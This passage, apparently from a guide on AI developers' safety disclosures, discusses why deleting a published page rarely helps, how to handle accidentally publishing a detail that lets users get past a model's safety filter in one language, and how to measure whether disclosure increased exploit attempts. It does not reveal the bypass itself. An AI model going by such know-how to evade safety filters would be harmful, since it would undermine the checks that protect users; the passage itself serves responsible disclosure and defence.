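Deleting a page doesn't take it out of circulation, because readers have saved copies, web archives keep old versions, journalists have quoted it, and AI models may have learned from it. Deletion mostly cuts off honest readers who would have followed a link to check a quotation, so it may help an extortionist. Leaving the page up with a dated correction is usually better.

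A developer that publishes a dangerous detail by mistake should replace the passage immediately, ask the archives to remove their copies, and assume that attackers have read it. If the name of the language in Passage C were published, engineers would have to repair the filter within days rather than wait until 1 March. The developer should also log the removal so that nobody restores the text later. METR took its vulnerable page offline during the May attacks, then put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw.

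### What would count as success

A disclosure succeeds if readers understand the risk and fewer people come to harm than if the developer had published a different version. The developer can test readers' understanding by giving the disclosure to 20 strangers and asking them what the model can do, and with which safeguards in place. Harm is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different version.

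Passage C lets the developer partly measure the effect of publication. In the earlier example, people made 140 attempts a month to exploit the gap without publication, and the filter would block about 113 of them. Chance alone would often move that figure by about 20 in either direction. If the new card raised the number of attempts to 200, the filter would block about 162, and the developer would notice. If it raised them to 150, the filter would block about 122, which would look like an ordinary month. The developer should also check whether blocked requests rose in other languages, in case abuse was increasing everywhere. After the repair, it can no longer compare the figures directly, because a better filter blocks more requests. It might also miss a capable group that needed only one answer.

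The log gives some evidence of whether too much is being kept secret. If nobody has reversed a redaction or let one expire in two years, the second reading has probably become a formality.

The number of misquotations is useful only alongside the number of accurate quotations. Two distorted quotations would be a good result out of 60 but a bad one out of three. If the searches find no quotations, the wording may be untested because hardly anyone read the card.
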